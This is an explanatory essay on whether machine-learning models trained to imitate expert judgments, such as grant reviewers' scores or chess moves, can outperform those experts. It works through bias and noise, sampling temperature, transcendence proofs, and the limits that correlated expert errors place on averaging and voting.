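# Whether models trained on expert judgments can exceed the experts they imitate

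## What it means to imitate experts and to exceed them

Developers can train a machine-learning model to reproduce experts' judgments, such as the score a reviewer gives a grant proposal or the move a player makes in chess. Psychologists asked decades ago whether such a model can judge better than the experts it imitates, and machine-learning researchers have taken up the question again. The answer depends mostly on the experts' mistakes, especially whether they all make the same ones.

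In grant review, for example, the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, introduced a specially trained model that flags proposals unlikely to win funding, to reduce reviewers' workload. The foundation's biomedical research programme draws 500 to 700 applications a year and has only recently begun to fund more than 5% of them, according to *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024). Around 200 reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and about 80 go on to interviews. Science|Business reported that the model screened out about one in six applications to one call, and that two human reviewers checked whether the rejections were fair.

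That model only has to predict what the reviewers would reject anyway. Suppose instead that a funder trained a model on every score its reviewers had ever given and then let the model choose proposals. It might choose better ones than the reviewers do, even though it learned only from their opinions, because it learned from all of them and no single reviewer has seen them all.

### Imitation training, outcome training and temperature

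Imitation training teaches a model to reproduce what experts said or chose, with no signal about whether they were right. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle at a crossroads. The model receives the expert's choice, "turn right", and learns to do the same in that situation, but it gets no information about whether turning left would have been better.

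When experts disagree, a model that outputs probabilities learns what share of them gives each answer. If six in ten reviewers would give a proposal a 5 and the other four a 3, a well-trained imitator puts 60% on the 5 and 40% on the 3. Its answer then depends on a sampling setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 5 six times in ten, so it reproduces the reviewers' disagreement. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answer. The usual formula raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the 5 a share of about 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 98% at 0.1. Close to zero, the model nearly always gives the most common answer, which has the same effect as taking a vote among the reviewers.

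Outcome training uses what later happened, such as whether an experiment worked or how often other researchers cited a paper. The essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls such signals "grounded rewards" and includes the measured tensile strength of a new material among its examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error towards a reward, is outcome training only when the reward comes from outcomes like these. If an expert rates a model's suggested experiment without anyone running it, the model is still learning what experts approve of.

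Many systems have been trained both by imitation and by reinforcement learning. AlphaProof, a mathematics program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning against a proof checker, whose verdicts don't depend on expert opinion. Silver and Sutton note that the coding skill of general-purpose models increasingly depends on running code and observing what happens, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. So even if a current frontier model forecasts experiments better than scientists do, imitation may not be the reason. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who named the phenomenon in *Transcendence*, deliberately left the later stages of chatbot training out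 of their analysis and trained their own chess models on human games.

### Bias and noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised a simple way of accounting for experts' mistakes in their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021). Bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the two equations:

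mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from some judges being harsher on average than others. Pattern noise comes from judges reacting differently to particular cases, as when one reviewer favors a method that another distrusts. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue and can lead the same reviewer to score the same proposal differently a week later.

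Wahid and colleagues point out that a bias in the everyday, psychological sense produces statistical bias when most judges share it and noise when it varies from judge to judge. For example, reviewers who all distrust unfamiliar ideas share an error, while reviewers who each favour their own speciality are noisy as a group.

An invented example shows what the difference does. Three reviewers score the same three proposals from 1 to 8:

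| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Reviewer B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Reviewer C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Panel mean | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, define level noise as the standard deviation of the judges' own means. Here those means are 5.3, 4.3 and 3.3, so the squared level noise is 0.67. Differences in harshness do not explain all of the disagreement. Reviewer A scores one point above the panel on average, but two points above it on the first proposal and the same as the panel on the second. Deviations like these add a squared pattern noise of 0.67, for a total of 1.33. We cannot tell from the table how much of that is occasion noise, because each reviewer scored each proposal only once.

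Now suppose the proposals' real merits are 5, 4 and 4. The reviewers' errors are then all noise and cancel when averaged, so the panel mean is exactly right. The reviewers' own mean squared errors average 1.33, and B, the best of them, has 0.67. A model that learned to predict the panel mean would be more accurate than every reviewer it learned from.

Suppose instead that the third proposal is an unusual idea whose real merit is 7. The scores and the noise are the same, but all three reviewers now undervalue the proposal, by three points on average. This shared error adds 3 to the mean squared error (three squared, divided by three proposals). The mean squared error is now 4.33 for the average reviewer, 3 for the panel mean, and 1.67 for Reviewer B, who therefore beats the panel. The model trained on these scores gives the same answers as before, but this time it does not exceed the best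 reviewer.

The table does not distinguish the two situations. Kahneman recommends that organisations run a "noise audit", in which many employees judge the same case. He stressed in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that the auditor need not know the correct answer. Executives at one insurer expected underwriters to differ by about 10%, and the actual difference was about 55%. Such an audit is inexpensive, and its results are often startling. But it measures only noise, so a group whose members all gave the same wrong answer would pass.

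The most frequent scores in the table are 4, 4 and 5, the same as B's, so a model that chose scores by vote would tie with B in both situations. Averaging and voting pool opinions differently, so a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Exceeding whom, and at what

Whether the model in the example "exceeds the experts" depends on which experts one means. The average expert is the easiest to exceed. Whenever reviewers disagree, the panel mean has a smaller squared error than the average reviewer, and the gap is exactly the squared noise (1.33 in both versions of the example). Beating the average expert is therefore weak evidence that the judgments are good. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a model shows transcendence only if it scores above the best single expert in its training data. That claim is more interesting but harder to test in practice,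 because people usually find out who the best expert was only afterwards, and over a handful of cases the top scorer may have been partly lucky.

The third bar is the pooled judgment of a panel, and funders often already have something close to this. British research councils typically collect several reviews of a proposal and then convene a panel to decide. A model that only averages reviewers' opinions can match their pooled judgment, but to exceed it the model must do something else as well, such as learning which reviewers are reliable on which topics.

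A model needs to be about as good as whoever it would replace, whether that is an ordinary reviewer or an expert panel. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six openly available models score 2,267 British grant applications. They suggest that such scores might replace one human reviewer at the first stage, but think they are too weak to replace expert review at the final panel.

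A claim also needs a yardstick, meaning whatever counts as the right answer. For research there are three usual choices, none of them clean.

Of the possible yardsticks, an experimental result depends least on opinion. But it shows whether an idea worked, which is not quite the same as whether it was worth trying. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a vaccine project that researchers must abandon because of unexpected side effects. Funding it may still have been a sound decision. Proposals that nobody funds usually produce no result, so judging by results tends to leave out the ones reviewers may have been wrong to reject.

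Citations exist for most published work and are easy to count. But they record what other researchers paid attention to, and those researchers may follow the same fashions as the reviewers.

Later expert opinion is the easiest measure of merit to collect and the most misleading. If later reviewers undervalue the third proposal just as the first ones did, its merit by this measure is 4 and the panel looks perfect, even though an experiment might have put it at 7. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues relay a related warning from the literature on automated review that close agreement between an algorithm and past reviewers may mean only that the algorithm has learned the reviewers' biases.

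In the British figures, the best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with those of a single reviewer, and two reviewers of the same proposal correlated at 0.24. The models were not trained on the reviewers' scores, so this is not a test of imitation. The lower correlation also doesn't establish that the model judged slightly worse than a reviewer, because reviewers may agree partly through shared error. This matters if each score is the sum of real merit, shared error and noise, all unrelated to one another. If the whole 0.24 reflected real merit, a judge who knew merit exactly would correlate with a single reviewer at the square root of 0.24, about 0.49. If only a quarter of it reflected merit and the rest was shared error, the same judge would correlate at about 0.24, no better than a second reviewer. If shared error made up more than three quarters of it, the judge's correlation would be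 lower than a second reviewer's.

The claim that a model exceeds experts can be checked only if it specifies what the model does better and which experts it is compared with. Evidence that a model predicts citations better than the average reviewer, for example, is not evidence that it predicts experimental results better than the pooled panel.

### Whether imitation sets a ceiling

The usual view in the imitation-learning literature is that imitation limits a model to the level of the experts it learns from. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write in their survey that "by design, the agent is not in general intended to outperform the expert", though they allow for methods that add some further mechanism. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) is more direct, stating that without a true reward or other correcting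 signal there is "no mechanism to improve beyond the expert's limitations". They propose letting the model try things out and learn from the rewards it gets.

Silver and Sutton apply the point to AI as a whole. They write that relying on human ratings given before anyone has seen an action's consequences "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the model cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They imagine a model trained on human thought and expert answers from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits living in objects. A model trained on material from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People had to make hypotheses and run experiments to get past each way of thinking.

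Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can outperform the experts it imitates, although they grant that "one might assume the model can, at best, match the performance of an expert". A model trained on many people implicitly takes a majority vote among them, and that vote can be better than any individual's judgment. They support this with proofs and with a chess model that, at low temperature, earned a higher rating than any player in its training data.

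These positions conflict less than they seem to. Silver and Sutton's ancient experts all held the same mistaken belief in spirits, so pooling their judgments could not have produced Newtonian mechanics. Zhang and colleagues say they study only the removal of "diverse human biases and errors". Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define "the expert" as one or more proficient agents taken together, so a claim that imitators do not outperform the expert can refer to one person or a whole crowd. If the members of a crowd err independently, an imitator can outperform each of them without exceeding their pooled judgment. The rest of the disagreement is empirical, and concerns how much of the error in a given field is noise and how much is shared.

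Whether models can exceed the experts they imitate has become a practical question for research judgment, the ability to tell which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same statement it wrote, "People still set our research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue". High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote. That share is weak evidence about ability, because choosing a direction takes far fewer words than writing the code, and the company may prefer to leave the choice to people. A model meant to take on that work could be trained on research outcomes, but these arrive slowly and can take a great deal of computing time or laboratory work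 to produce, whereas researchers' past choices and reviews already exist in bulk.

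## Proofs about when an imitator can beat the best expert

Zhang and colleagues prove their results in a simplified setting where the model imitates its experts perfectly. There are k experts and a fixed list of possible answers to each question. An expert need not be consistent: expert i gives answer y to question x with some probability, written fᵢ(y|x). For each training question, one expert picked at random supplies the answer, so the training data follow the average of the experts' probabilities, or mixture:

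f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

Each answer also has a reward, r(x, y), which measures how good it is. The model never sees the rewards. They serve only to score the experts and the model on a set of test questions. If R stands for the average reward on those questions, transcendence means that

R(model) > the largest of R(f₁), R(f₂), …, R(fₖ)

The model has unlimited data and can represent any pattern of answers, so it learns the mixture exactly.

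### Why temperature matters

At a temperature of 1, such a model behaves as if it picked an expert at random for each question and gave that expert's answer. Its score is therefore the average of the experts' scores. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores 60%. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so exact imitation can't beat the best expert. This is Proposition 1, and it holds whatever mistakes the experts make.

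Proposition 2 concerns lower temperatures. As the temperature approaches zero, the model's answers become those that would win a vote among the experts, and its score approaches the score of that vote. So the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, the vote does. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different temperature formula from the usual one, but the two agree close to zero and the proof needs nothing more.)

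The proposition leaves open whether the vote is any good. Suppose experts choose the best of five options 40% of the time and each of the other four 15% of the time. Their mistakes are scattered, so the best option wins the vote easily. Now suppose that one wrong option is tempting and draws 45% of the answers, while the best option still gets 40% and the other three get 5% each. The experts are exactly as accurate as before, but the vote is always wrong. With the usual formula, the model chooses the best option this often:

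| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | One tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

When a tempting mistake is the experts' most common answer, lowering the temperature raises accuracy slightly before accuracy collapses, because a moderate temperature removes the rare mistakes before the most common answer displaces the second most common. A small gain from lowering the temperature slightly is therefore poor evidence that the experts' most common answer is right.

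To beat every expert, the vote also needs different people to be right at different times, or each person to be right only some of the time. If the same 40% of experts were right on every question, the best expert would already score 100% and the vote could only tie. In their summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues imagine a chess novice who plays in front of an audience of weak players and makes whichever move most of them shout out. Each spectator might blunder once or twice in a game, but the novice blunders only when most of the audience makes the same mistake at the same moment.

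The voting half of the argument dates to 1785, when Condorcet showed that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended the result to votes over many options, as the five-option example requires. Other philosophers doubt how much such theorems establish about real groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in tension, and that the premises behind the claim that "huge groups are infallible" lack justification. Researchers, for example, gain their competence partly by studying the same textbooks and published results, which makes their judgments less independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes attempts to derive rival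 theorems, in which a fairly small group does best or even an enormous one can be wrong.

### One noisy expert, or several specialists

Proposition 3 covers a single expert who picks an answer completely at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives a correct one. In the scattered example, ρ is 75%. The expert knows the best option 25% of the time and picks it by luck another 15%, for a total of 40%. As long as ρ is below 100%, the expert picks the right answer more often than any wrong one, so a model trained on the expert's answers will pick it almost every time at a low enough temperature. A model can therefore beat a single expert by being more consistent. It could not do this if the expert had a settled preference for a wrong answer.

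Proposition 4 is about several specialists who are each always right in one field and guess at random in the others. With five fields and five options per question, the specialist in a question's field adds 20 percentage points to the right answer, and the other four experts' guesses add 16 points to every option. The right answer therefore gets 36% and each wrong one gets 16%. If the test questions cover all five fields equally, each specialist scores 36%, and so does the model at a temperature of 1. At a temperature close to zero, the model scores 100%. The test has to include at least two fields, because otherwise the specialist in the only field tested already scores 100%.

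This result depends heavily on the assumption that experts outside their field guess evenly. If they do, one expert who knows the answer can outvote any number who don't. With ten specialists instead of five, for example, the right answer still leads each wrong option by 28% to 18%. But if the nine outsiders share a mild preference for one wrong option, choosing it about 29% of the time instead of 20%, that option ties with the right answer, and any stronger preference makes the vote wrong.

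When experts disagree, a low temperature can improve a model trained on all of them even if it would worsen a model trained on any one of them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three options, of which the middle one is correct. Suppose one expert chooses the left option 55% of the time and the middle one 45%, while another chooses the right-hand option 55% of the time and the middle one 45%. At a temperature near zero, a model trained on either expert alone would always be wrong. Together, the two experts choose the middle option 45% of the time and each of the others 27.5%, so a model trained on both would always be right.

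### Three ways past the best expert

These results all assume that the experts are equally likely to answer any given question. Zhang and colleagues say that without this assumption, a model might beat the experts even at a temperature of 1. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines that possibility and distinguishes three ways an imitator can exceed its sources.

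Skill denoising is the voting effect already described. The experts all answer the same kinds of questions, the model is tested only on those kinds, and the experts' unrelated errors cancel out.

Skill selection works when experts differ in what they write about. A lawyer comments on legal questions more often than a cryptographer does, so a model that learns the typical answer to a legal question mostly learns a lawyer's answer, without anyone having to label the lawyer as an expert. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, which would make a vote among everyone give the wrong answer. Selection can still succeed if the people with the misconception seldom write about the topic.

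For two experts, a and b, they derive a condition that the data must meet. Let g(a|x) be the probability that expert a, rather than b, is the source of the training text on question x, and let r(a) and r(b) be the rewards that the two experts' answers earn on that question. Theorem 2.1 states that transcendence requires

average over the test questions of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0

In words, the expert who is better on a question should tend to be the one who writes more about it.

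Suppose two specialists are right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field. A model that imitates their combined text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time in either field. Each specialist averages only 70% across the two fields, so the model scores 12 points higher than either without lowering the temperature. If each specialist wrote half the text in both fields, the model would only match them at 70%, and if each wrote 80% of the text in the *other's* field, it would fall to 58%.

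The proof adds the model's lead over expert a to its lead over expert b. In the example, each lead is 0.12, so the quantity in the theorem is 0.24. Transcendence requires both leads to be positive, but their sum can be positive even if one is negative, so meeting the theorem's condition doesn't guarantee transcendence. If a were right 90% of the time in both fields and wrote 80% of the text in both, while b were right 50% of the time in both, the quantity would still be 0.24 and the mixture would still score 82%, but a would score 90%. Selection works only if each expert is better than the other in some field and writes mostly in that field.

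Skill generalization concerns questions that appear nowhere in the training data and that no single expert can answer. Abreu and colleagues study facts that chain together. If one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer received, a model might work out which award the film's writer received. To explain why a model would learn to chain facts, they compare two ways of fitting the training data. It can memorise every chained answer separately, or it can store the single facts and apply a general rule for joining them. They assume that the model prefers whichever solution takes less to store. It will then learn the rule if

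number of chained examples ≥ number of single facts + a fixed cost for the joining rule

With 1,000 single facts and a fixed cost of 50, this takes at least 1,050 chained examples. These must come from within individual experts' fields, since nobody in this setting writes about chains that cross fields. An item with three facts leading to it and four leading away from it yields twelve chains if one expert knows all seven facts, but none if one expert knows the three and another knows the four. So a model learns to combine facts across fields only if it has seen enough examples of experts combining facts within their own fields. The argument also assumes, without proving it, that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, combining facts across fields was the hardest of the three ways to achieve.

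### Cunningham's earlier argument

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023), an earlier blog post by an economist, lists five reasons why an imitator might outperform the humans it imitates. Three of them closely match the taxonomy: noise (denoising), specialization (selection) and interpolation (generalization). Cunningham's model of specialization and interpolation is abstract, but invented numbers make it easy to follow.

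Suppose an experiment normally yields 8 grams of a product. Researcher A tried a different catalyst and got 4 grams. Researcher B tried a different heating schedule and got 6. Neither tried both changes together. A model trained on both sets of results can subtract both losses and predict 2 grams, which neither researcher could have worked out alone. The prediction is right if the effects of the two changes add up, which is an assumption of Cunningham's model. It may be wrong if the catalyst behaves differently under the new heating schedule.

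Now suppose both researchers also write down guesses about experiments they have never tried. Cunningham conjectures that the imitator then learns the average of their beliefs. In his model, B would guess that the new catalyst reduces the yield by 7 grams, while A knows that it reduces it by 4. The imitator averages these to 5.5 and predicts a yield of 2.5 grams for an experiment that A has run and knows to yield 4. Training on the added guesses has made the model less accurate than A on A's own subject. Cunningham concludes that language models work as well as they do because people tend to write about what they know. He gives conspiracy theories and partisan politics as topics where the most talkative people may be the least accurate.

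Cunningham's two remaining reasons have no counterpart in the taxonomy. One is that a model may bring better starting assumptions to the data than people do. For example, a model trained on old astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer of the time had noticed. It would still answer as those astronomers would if asked where Venus will be on a given date, but it might give the true position if asked to complete a record of where observers saw Venus on that date. He offers this only as a hypothetical and says he knows of no clear-cut example. The hypothetical also stretches the idea of imitating judgments, because the records contain observations of the world as well as experts' opinions about it.

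The other reason is that people have tacit knowledge, and can often recognise a good picture or a persuasive paragraph that they could not have produced. A model that has learned their ratings can search a huge number of candidates for the one they would rate highest. The same could work for research proposals, but Cunningham's derivation assumes that people's tacit judgment is perfect. If reviewers overrate proposals that use fashionable terms, a search for the highest predicted score will turn up proposals full of those terms.

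Cunningham also separates four standards of "superhuman" performance. The first three are beating the average person, people's averaged answer and the best individual. The fourth and hardest is beating, on every question, the person who does best on that question. He argues that cancelling noise and combining specialisms can meet the first three standards but not the fourth, which would take interpolation, better starting assumptions or tacit knowledge. In Proposition 4, for example, the model beats every specialist overall but only equals each specialist in their own field.

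### How well the assumptions fit research judgment

The proofs about voting assume that every expert answers every kind of question, but grant reviewers see only the proposals that a funder sends them. If funders match proposals to reviewers well, this is what skill selection requires. But most reviewers also score some proposals they are barely qualified to judge, and in the data a guess looks the same as an informed score. The catalyst example above shows the harm this can do.

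The assumption of unlimited data is less realistic, because a proposal typically gets only a handful of reviews. If three experts vote on a question from the scattered example, with ties broken at random, the vote is right 46% of the time. One expert is right 40% of the time, and the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of experts grows. It takes about 30 answers for the best option's expected lead over any one rival to reach twice its standard error. For the expert in Proposition 3 who guesses 99% of the time, it takes about 16,000. In practice, a model makes up for the shortage of reviews by pooling those of similar proposals, which helps least with a proposal unlike any before it.

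Real models also can't represent every possible pattern of answers, and this limitation sometimes helps. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) has an exact result for a model trained on a weighted average of several imperfect supervisors' labels. The model outputs the closest fit to those labels that it can represent, so it inherits only the part of the pooled error that it can represent too:

model's error = error it would have with perfect labels + the part of the pooled error it can represent

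Suppose the mean squared error is 0.30 for a panel, 0.25 for its best reviewer, and 0.05 for a model trained on perfect labels. If only 0.10 of the panel's error follows patterns the model can learn, a model trained on the panel's judgments has an error of 0.15, lower than both the panel's and the best reviewer's. An imitator can in this way exceed its experts' pooled judgment, not just their individual judgments. The model would not reproduce errors caused by a reviewer's bad mood on a particular afternoon, since nothing in the proposal predicts them, but it would reproduce a common prejudice against small laboratories, which it can easily learn.

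Zhang and colleagues also assume a finite list of answers, which suits chess moves and scores from 1 to 8 but suits open questions such as "what should this laboratory study next?" much less well. If 60% of experts name good projects but split evenly among ten of them, each project gets 6% of the vote and loses to a fashionable, mediocre project with 10%. Asking experts to choose from a short list avoids this problem but requires someone to write the list.

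Finally, the proofs about denoising and selection assume that test questions resemble training questions. Zhang and colleagues concede that this assumption fails even in chess, where players are very unlikely to have faced the same position after about move 15. They argue that their model can still play well because it represents similar positions in similar ways. The assumption fits research judgment even less well, since much of the value of that judgment lies in assessing ideas that nobody has assessed before. A model may still do well on a new proposal that resembles old ones in relevant ways, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

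Zhang and colleagues state a limit on their result, partly because they expect people worried about superintelligence to cite it. They write that denoising is no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions that no human expert could devise. This is because the answer that wins the vote is always one that some experts already give. With skill generalization, a model can answer questions that no expert could, but it does so by combining facts that experts already hold. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out what they call "skill discovery".

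## Why averaging cannot remove errors that experts share

Because averaging and voting cancel only the errors that differ between experts, correlated errors limit how much a larger panel can help.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Suppose n experts score the same proposals. Each expert's errors have a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. The variance of the summed errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², two for each pair of experts. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

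variance of the average error = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same. When ρ is positive, each expert's error behaves like the sum of a common part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging cancels the private parts but leaves the common part unchanged.

An average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts, meaning how many independent experts the panel is worth:

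effective number of experts = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When experts' errors have a positive correlation ρ, any number of experts is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and infinitely many are equivalent to 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) called such upper bounds "remarkably low".

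| Correlation between errors | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If each reviewer's typical error is 1.5 points, the average of ten independent reviewers is typically off by 0.47 points. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by 0.91 points, and no number of reviewers brings this below 0.82. That is still much better than 1.5, so correlated errors don't by themselves prevent an imitator from beating experts who are all equally good. But a reviewer with a typical error of 0.7 points would beat the average of any number of these reviewers.

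Measuring the correlation between errors requires knowing the right answers. It is easier to measure how closely experts' judgments agree, and a formula that Hogarth published in 1978 uses that instead. It concerns validity, the correlation between a judgment and the outcome it is meant to predict. As Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, present it, the formula is

validity of the average = average validity of one expert × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)r])

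where r is the average correlation between two experts' judgments. For example, Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast its yearly page sales. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. By Hogarth's formula, the average forecast would have 1.26 times the validity of a typical individual's, and a panel of unlimited size would reach only 1.29 times.

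The square root contains the same expression as the effective number of experts, but r and ρ measure different things. Two perfect forecasters would agree completely and make no errors. High agreement therefore limits how much a panel can improve on its members, but doesn't show whether they are accurate. If the 0.24 correlation between British grant reviewers came entirely from merit, the average of ten reviewers' scores would correlate with merit at 0.87, and this correlation would approach 1 as the panel grew. If only a quarter of the 0.24 came from merit and the rest from shared error, the average of ten scores would correlate with merit at 0.44, and no panel could exceed 0.5.

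Hogarth's analysis also implies that a panel can gain more from a new member who disagrees with the others than from one who is more accurate. Suppose a reviewer's errors have a variance of 1. Averaging with an equally accurate colleague whose errors correlate with the reviewer's at 0.8 reduces the variance to 0.9. Averaging instead with a less accurate colleague, whose errors have a variance of 1.5 but are uncorrelated with the reviewer's, reduces it to 0.63. A funder can take this into account when choosing reviewers, but an imitator weights experts by how much training data they supply, so a large group of like-minded reviewers can outweigh a few independent ones.

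### Correlated votes

Correlated errors also limit the accuracy of majority votes, and therefore of models at a temperature near zero. But Condorcet's conclusion does not require full independence. Lundberg (2017) summarises Ladha's 1992 finding that the majority of a large group is still almost certain to be right if the average correlation between voters' information goes to zero as the group grows. Adding people from other fields might lower this correlation, but adding more graduates of the same few doctoral programmes probably would not.

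Kaniovski (2008) studied groups whose members are equally competent and whose votes are equally correlated. In one model of these groups, positive correlation makes the majority less likely to be right, and adding members can make the decision worse until the group reaches a certain size.

The correlation alone does not determine how accurate a vote will be. Suppose every voter is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. In one group, all the voters copy the same textbook on 30% of the questions, and the textbook is right on 60% of those. They judge the remaining questions independently, so if the group is very large, its majority vote is almost always right on them. The vote's overall accuracy is about 18% + 70% = 88%.

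In another group, nobody copies anyone, but 30% of the questions are misleading. Each voter is right on about 19% of the misleading questions and 78% of the others. If the group is very large, its majority vote is wrong on every misleading question and right on every other question, for an accuracy of 70%. In both groups, the correlation between two voters' correctness is about 0.3. Lowering a model's temperature would help much more if the model were trained on the first group's answers than on the second's.

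### Why experts agree

Broomell and Budescu treat each expert's opinion as a weighted average of cues, such as medical test results, plus random noise. In their model, two experts agree more when there are more cues, the cues correlate with one another, and the experts give them similar weights. They agree less when their opinions are noisy or when each relies heavily on a few cues. The correlation between the cues usually matters most.

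Suppose reviewers judge a grant proposal from eight cues, such as the applicant's publication record and the laboratory's reputation, and any two cues correlate at 0.5. One reviewer averages four of the cues and another averages the other four. Each score also includes random noise with one-ninth the variance of that reviewer's average. By Broomell and Budescu's formula, the two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.72, although they have no cue in common. Reviewers who look at different parts of an application may therefore be less independent than they seem.

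They tested the model on 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts, who judged the worth of unnamed players from four or five statistics. The experts' judgments correlated at 0.61 in the group whose statistics were least related to one another, and at 0.88 in the group whose statistics were most closely related. The model correctly ranked all four groups by correlation, and its predictions were off by at most 0.08. The test was small, and the weights and noise levels used in the predictions came from the same experts' judgments.

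Shared training also increases agreement among experts. Broomell and Budescu quote a 1986 comment by Morris that experts in a field often have similar academic backgrounds and overlapping methods, and that they hear one another's views in open discussion. Even so, Broomell and Budescu found that an additional judge typically improves a group more than an additional cue does, so a funder that wants more independent opinions will usually do better to add reviewers than to give the existing ones more information.

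Experts share an error when the evidence is incomplete or when they misread it in the same way. If a drug has a side effect that no one could foresee from the proposal, every reviewer will overrate the project. A model that reads the same proposal will too, so the best reviewer has no advantage over it. If most reviewers instead undervalue something the proposal clearly describes, a single reviewer who reads it correctly can judge the project more accurately than both the panel and a model trained on the panel's scores.

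### Errors that change the ranking

The variance formula covers errors that vary from proposal to proposal around a mean of zero. Experts may also share a constant bias, b, such as scoring everything a point too low. This adds b² to the mean squared error however many experts there are, but it leaves the ranking of proposals intact. An error tied to a feature of the proposal, such as its novelty, can change the ranking. In the invented example below, both kinds of error lower the scores by one point on average:

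| | True merit | Novelty (0 to 3) | Score with a constant bias | Score with a novelty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Proposal 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Proposal 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Proposal 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A funder with money for two projects should choose proposals 1 and 2. It still chooses them with the constant bias, but with the novelty penalty it chooses 2 and 3 and misses proposal 1, the best of the four.

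A constant bias does matter if the funder sets a pass mark or compares fields whose reviewers have different biases. If physicists score everything one point lower than biologists do, the bias is constant within physics but distorts the ranking of physics proposals against biology ones.

### What a trained network keeps

A network trained on many reviewers' scores tends to lose their random errors and keep the novelty penalty, because it can predict the penalty from the proposal. Each score is the sum of three parts:

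score = m(x) + s(x) + ε

Here m(x) is the merit of proposal x, s(x) is the error that reviewers share on proposals like it, and ε is random error that averages zero for any given proposal. If the network predicts h(x), its expected squared error on new scores is

average of [m(x) + s(x) − h(x)]² + variance of ε

Nothing the network learns can reduce the variance of ε. The other term is zero only if the network predicts the sum of merit and shared error, h(x) = m(x) + s(x). If it predicted the true merits in the table, its squared error against the reviewers' scores would be 2.5 higher than if it reproduced the novelty penalty, so training would push it away from the true merits. Testing it on scores set aside from training would not reveal the problem, because those scores contain the same penalty.

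More data reduces the random error but makes the network's estimate of the shared error more precise. Suppose reviewers take one point off highly novel proposals, and their random errors are typically 1.5 points in either direction. Averaged over four reviews, the random error is typically about 0.75 points, which could hide the penalty. Over 400 reviews, it falls to about 0.075 points, and the network can learn the penalty almost exactly. A large network can also memorise the random errors in its training data, which makes its predictions worse, but it cannot predict the random error in a new review.

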